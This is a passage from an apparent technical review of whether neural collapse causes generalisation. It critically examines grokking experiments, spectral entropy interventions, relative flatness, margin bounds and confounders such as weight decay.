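The weights $w(x)$ make $\rho$ equal to 1 at every point of $X$, and $t$ sets the distance scale. Each image's ratio is its coverage by its own class divided by its coverage by the whole training set, excluding the image itself if it is a training image. A high ratio means that the image lies among others of its own class. The ratio changed in nearly the same way during training with and without the anti-collapse term.

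Torkamani and colleagues conclude that their ratio does not depend on neural collapse. However, they computed it from the class scores, which are the final layer's output. If the anti-collapse term mostly scattered the features along directions that don't affect these scores, the scores would look the same in both networks, as they did. The two runs were also not closely matched, since the ordinary network trained on 50,000 images for 400 epochs and the other on 40,000 for 250. The comparison also uses this ratio rather than accuracy, so it adds little to the case that collapse is unnecessary.

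### What grokking shows about timing

In ordinary training, a network fits its training data and learns to generalise at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which change causes the other. In grokking, by contrast, the network memorises its training set early, does badly on new examples for thousands of steps, and then improves abruptly on them.

Han and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer for a million steps on half of the examples in modular arithmetic tasks, such as predicting $x+y \bmod p$. Clustering, indicated by a fall in NCC, began while the network was still memorising, and NCC then dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. They argue that clustering does not track generalisation reliably, because it started before the improvement. The timing shows that a little clustering is not enough for generalisation, but clustering could still play a causal role, since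 causes normally come before their effects and the steepest fall in NCC coincided with the improvement.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, make the opposite case, that shrinking within-class variance explains the late improvement. Their argument has three steps. The first bounds the error on new examples:

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\sum_{c}p(c)\sum_{k\neq c}\Bigl(1+\frac{m_{ck}^2}{v_c}\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

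Here $p(c)$ is the frequency of class $c$, $v_c$ is the variance of its features over all possible examples, and $m_{ck}$ is the distance from its mean to the boundary with class $k$, or zero if the mean is on the wrong side. Features are measured relative to the longest one, so rescaling them all doesn't change the bound. Lower variance makes the bound smaller, but with ten classes and the same ratio of $m_{ck}^2$ to $v_c$ for every pair, the bound is only informative when that ratio is more than eight.

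The second step links this variance to the variance on the training set. The gap between them is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_c}$, where $n_c$ is the number of training examples in the class, times a factor that grows with the size of the network's weights. The third step is a proof that gradient descent on squared error, with learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, reaches a low loss after about $1/\eta$ steps and a low training variance after about $1/(\lambda\eta)$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $\lambda=0.01$, the second takes a hundred times as many steps as the first, which would produce a long delay between fitting the data and generalising.

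One experiment used a four-layer fully connected network trained on MNIST, with initial weights eight times the usual size to induce grokking. At every weight decay tested, training variance fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network first fitted its training set. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen sooner. The results were averaged over five seeds.

The theory is more rigorous about the training set than about new examples. Its time scales are upper limits on when each change happens, so they do not rule out the variance falling earlier. The second step also has to fail on random labels, where training variance can vanish while the network learns nothing general. Only the weight-size factor in the bound can distinguish that case from one where the network does generalize. Weight decay shrinks the weights as well as the training variance, so it could improve accuracy independently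 of collapse. Because the experiment varied weight decay, it cannot separate the effect of collapse from the effect of smaller weights.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, intervened on the features. They measured how evenly the features vary across directions using the normalised entropy of the feature covariance matrix's eigenvalues, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i/\log d$, where $p_i$ is each eigenvalue's share of the total and $d$ is the number of dimensions. This entropy is 1 when the features vary equally in all directions and 0 when they vary in only one. In all ten runs on modular arithmetic, the entropy fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised, on average 1,020 steps earlier.

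Mixing the features during training to keep the entropy from falling delayed grokking by an average of 5,020 steps. With the weights also rescaled to the size they would have had without mixing, the delay was 8,304 steps. This is fairly good evidence that the arrangement of the features matters, not just the size of the weights, although mixing could also slow learning in other ways.

But low entropy is different from neural collapse. A network that had fully collapsed on addition modulo 97 would have 97 class means, which vary equally in 96 directions. With $d$ feature dimensions, its entropy would be $\log 96/\log d$, which is below 0.61 only if $d$ is roughly 1,800 or more. Truong and colleagues also saw the entropy collapse in simple fully connected networks that never generalised.

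### Flatness as the alternative explanation

Han and colleagues propose that flatness, rather than collapse, is what good generalisation needs. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely alter the training loss. Their measure, relative flatness, takes the curvature of the loss in the final layer's weights and scales it by the size of those weights, which prevents a simple rescaling from changing the answer. A low value means a flat solution. For cross-entropy they compute it as

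$$\kappa=\|W\|_F^2\,\bigl(1-\|p\|^2\bigr)\,\|h\|^2,$$

averaged over examples, where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. The middle factor measures uncertainty. It is zero when the network is certain of its answer and 0.9 when it gives ten classes equal probability. In the grokking runs, $\kappa$ stayed high during memorisation and dropped only when the network began to generalise.

They then proved that collapse leads to flatness, which would explain why the two so often appear together. Suppose collapse is exact, with every class mean a distance $M$ from the global mean and each classifier vector $s$ times its centred class mean. The correct class then outscores every other by $s\delta$, where $\delta=M^2K/(K-1)$, so each wrong class has a probability below $e^{-s\delta}$. The squared size of the weights is $s^2KM^2$. Combining these gives

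$$\kappa\;\le\;s^2K^3M^4\,\frac{e^{-s\delta}}{\bigl(1+(K-1)e^{-s\delta}\bigr)^2}.$$

The exponential eventually outweighs $s^2$, so the bound goes to zero as $s$ grows. With ten classes and $M=1$, it is about 90 at $s=5$ and 0.00009 at $s=20$.

The geometry is identical in those two cases. All the flatness comes from the larger classifier weights, which make the network more confident, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that collapse by itself guarantees nothing. The effect doesn't require collapse either. Scaling up the weights of any classifier that separates its training examples drives the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and $\kappa$ towards zero, even if the network has memorised random labels. Neither collapse nor flatness is therefore sufficient for good accuracy, and Han and colleagues' account adds the condition that the training features represent the wider data well.

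To test whether flatness is necessary, they trained networks with a term that rewards a high $\kappa$ and later removed it.

| | CIFAR-10, ResNet | ImageNet-100, ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy with the term kept throughout | about 60% | about 38% |
| Best validation accuracy | about 78% | about 43% |
| Epoch at which they removed the term | 200 | 150 |
| $\kappa$ just before removal | 2,210 | 22,213 |
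| $\kappa$ at the end of training | 1.9 | 313 |

Accuracy rose sharply after the removal, much as it does in grokking. Two small language models fine-tuned to classify sentence sentiment behaved similarly. Suppressing flatness clearly reduced accuracy, unlike suppressing collapse.

This term works directly against the training loss, because cross-entropy falls as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer, while a high $\kappa$ requires uncertainty. To keep training stable, Han and colleagues fixed the length of every feature at 1 and capped the size of the final layer's weights at 50. With these limits, $\kappa$ cannot exceed $50^2\times 0.9=2{,}250$ on CIFAR-10. The measured value was 98% of that maximum, which is possible only if the probabilities in the formula were almost equal across the ten classes.

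So the intervention kept the network extremely unsure about its training images. That would be expected to lower accuracy, and sharpness need not be the reason. When they removed the term, they also stopped fixing the feature lengths and used standard regularisation to help accuracy recover, so more than one thing changed. They also note that encouraging extra flatness does not improve accuracy much. The experiment is good evidence that interfering with the final layer can delay generalisation, but weaker evidence that a lack of flatness causes the delay.

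### Margins as a reason for late gains

The gains after zero training error still need an explanation, and margins offer a plausible one. An example's margin is the amount by which its correct class outscores another. Gao and colleagues start from the fact that the cross-entropy can approach zero only if every margin grows without limit. They then bound the error on new examples. Leaving out smaller terms, the bound is

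$$\text{error}\;\lesssim\;\text{training error}\;+\;\sum_{y}p(y)\sum_{y'\neq y}\frac{\mathcal{R}}{\gamma_{yy'}},$$

where $\gamma_{yy'}$ is the smallest margin between classes $y$ and $y'$ on the training set, and $\mathcal{R}$ measures how flexible the network is. Once the training error is zero, only the second term can improve, and it does so as the margins grow. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the smallest margin kept rising as the loss fell.

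However, margins measured this way can be misleading, because doubling the final layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any of the network's decisions. It also doubles the range of functions that $\mathcal{R}$ covers. A real improvement requires larger margins relative to the size of the weights and features. Collapse contributes to this because the simplex gives the largest equal margins for vectors of a given length.

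Margins also grow when a network is trained on random labels, where accuracy on new images cannot improve, so the bound must be too loose to be informative in that case. The margin argument also does not explain why ImageNet accuracy fell for the ResNet and the DenseNet. Even if larger margins do raise accuracy, the benefit would come from the margin growth rather than from collapse, which is the state that growth ends in. A network could gain most of the benefit by moving its few worst-placed examples away from the class boundaries, without shrinking each class to a point.

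### Causes that collapse and accuracy share

Weight decay is the most obvious common cause of collapse and better accuracy. In Sakamoto and Sato's runs, it made variance fall and accuracy rise earlier. Training time is another common cause, because a longer run allows more collapse along with all the other changes that happen late in training. More data, by contrast, improves accuracy but slows collapse on the training set.

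The choice of loss also affects collapse. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* reports that fully connected networks trained with cross-entropy reached 100% training accuracy by epoch 10, but their within-class variance stayed above 7% of the between-class variance throughout 600 epochs. Switching to squared error brought this ratio below 1%. Both too little and too much weight decay prevented collapse. Ordinary training choices can therefore produce networks that fit their training data equally well but differ greatly in collapse, and many of those choices also affect accuracy on new examples.

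When researchers separate collapse from these shared causes, its link with accuracy mostly weakens. Changing how weight decay enters the optimiser altered the geometry but hardly affected accuracy, and clustering the features of rare classes more tightly lowered accuracy on those classes. No test has yet prevented clustering in the directions the classifier uses, in a network with competitive accuracy, while keeping the data, weight decay and training time the same. Han and colleagues came closest with a network that reached 94% accuracy, but its features collapsed anyway.
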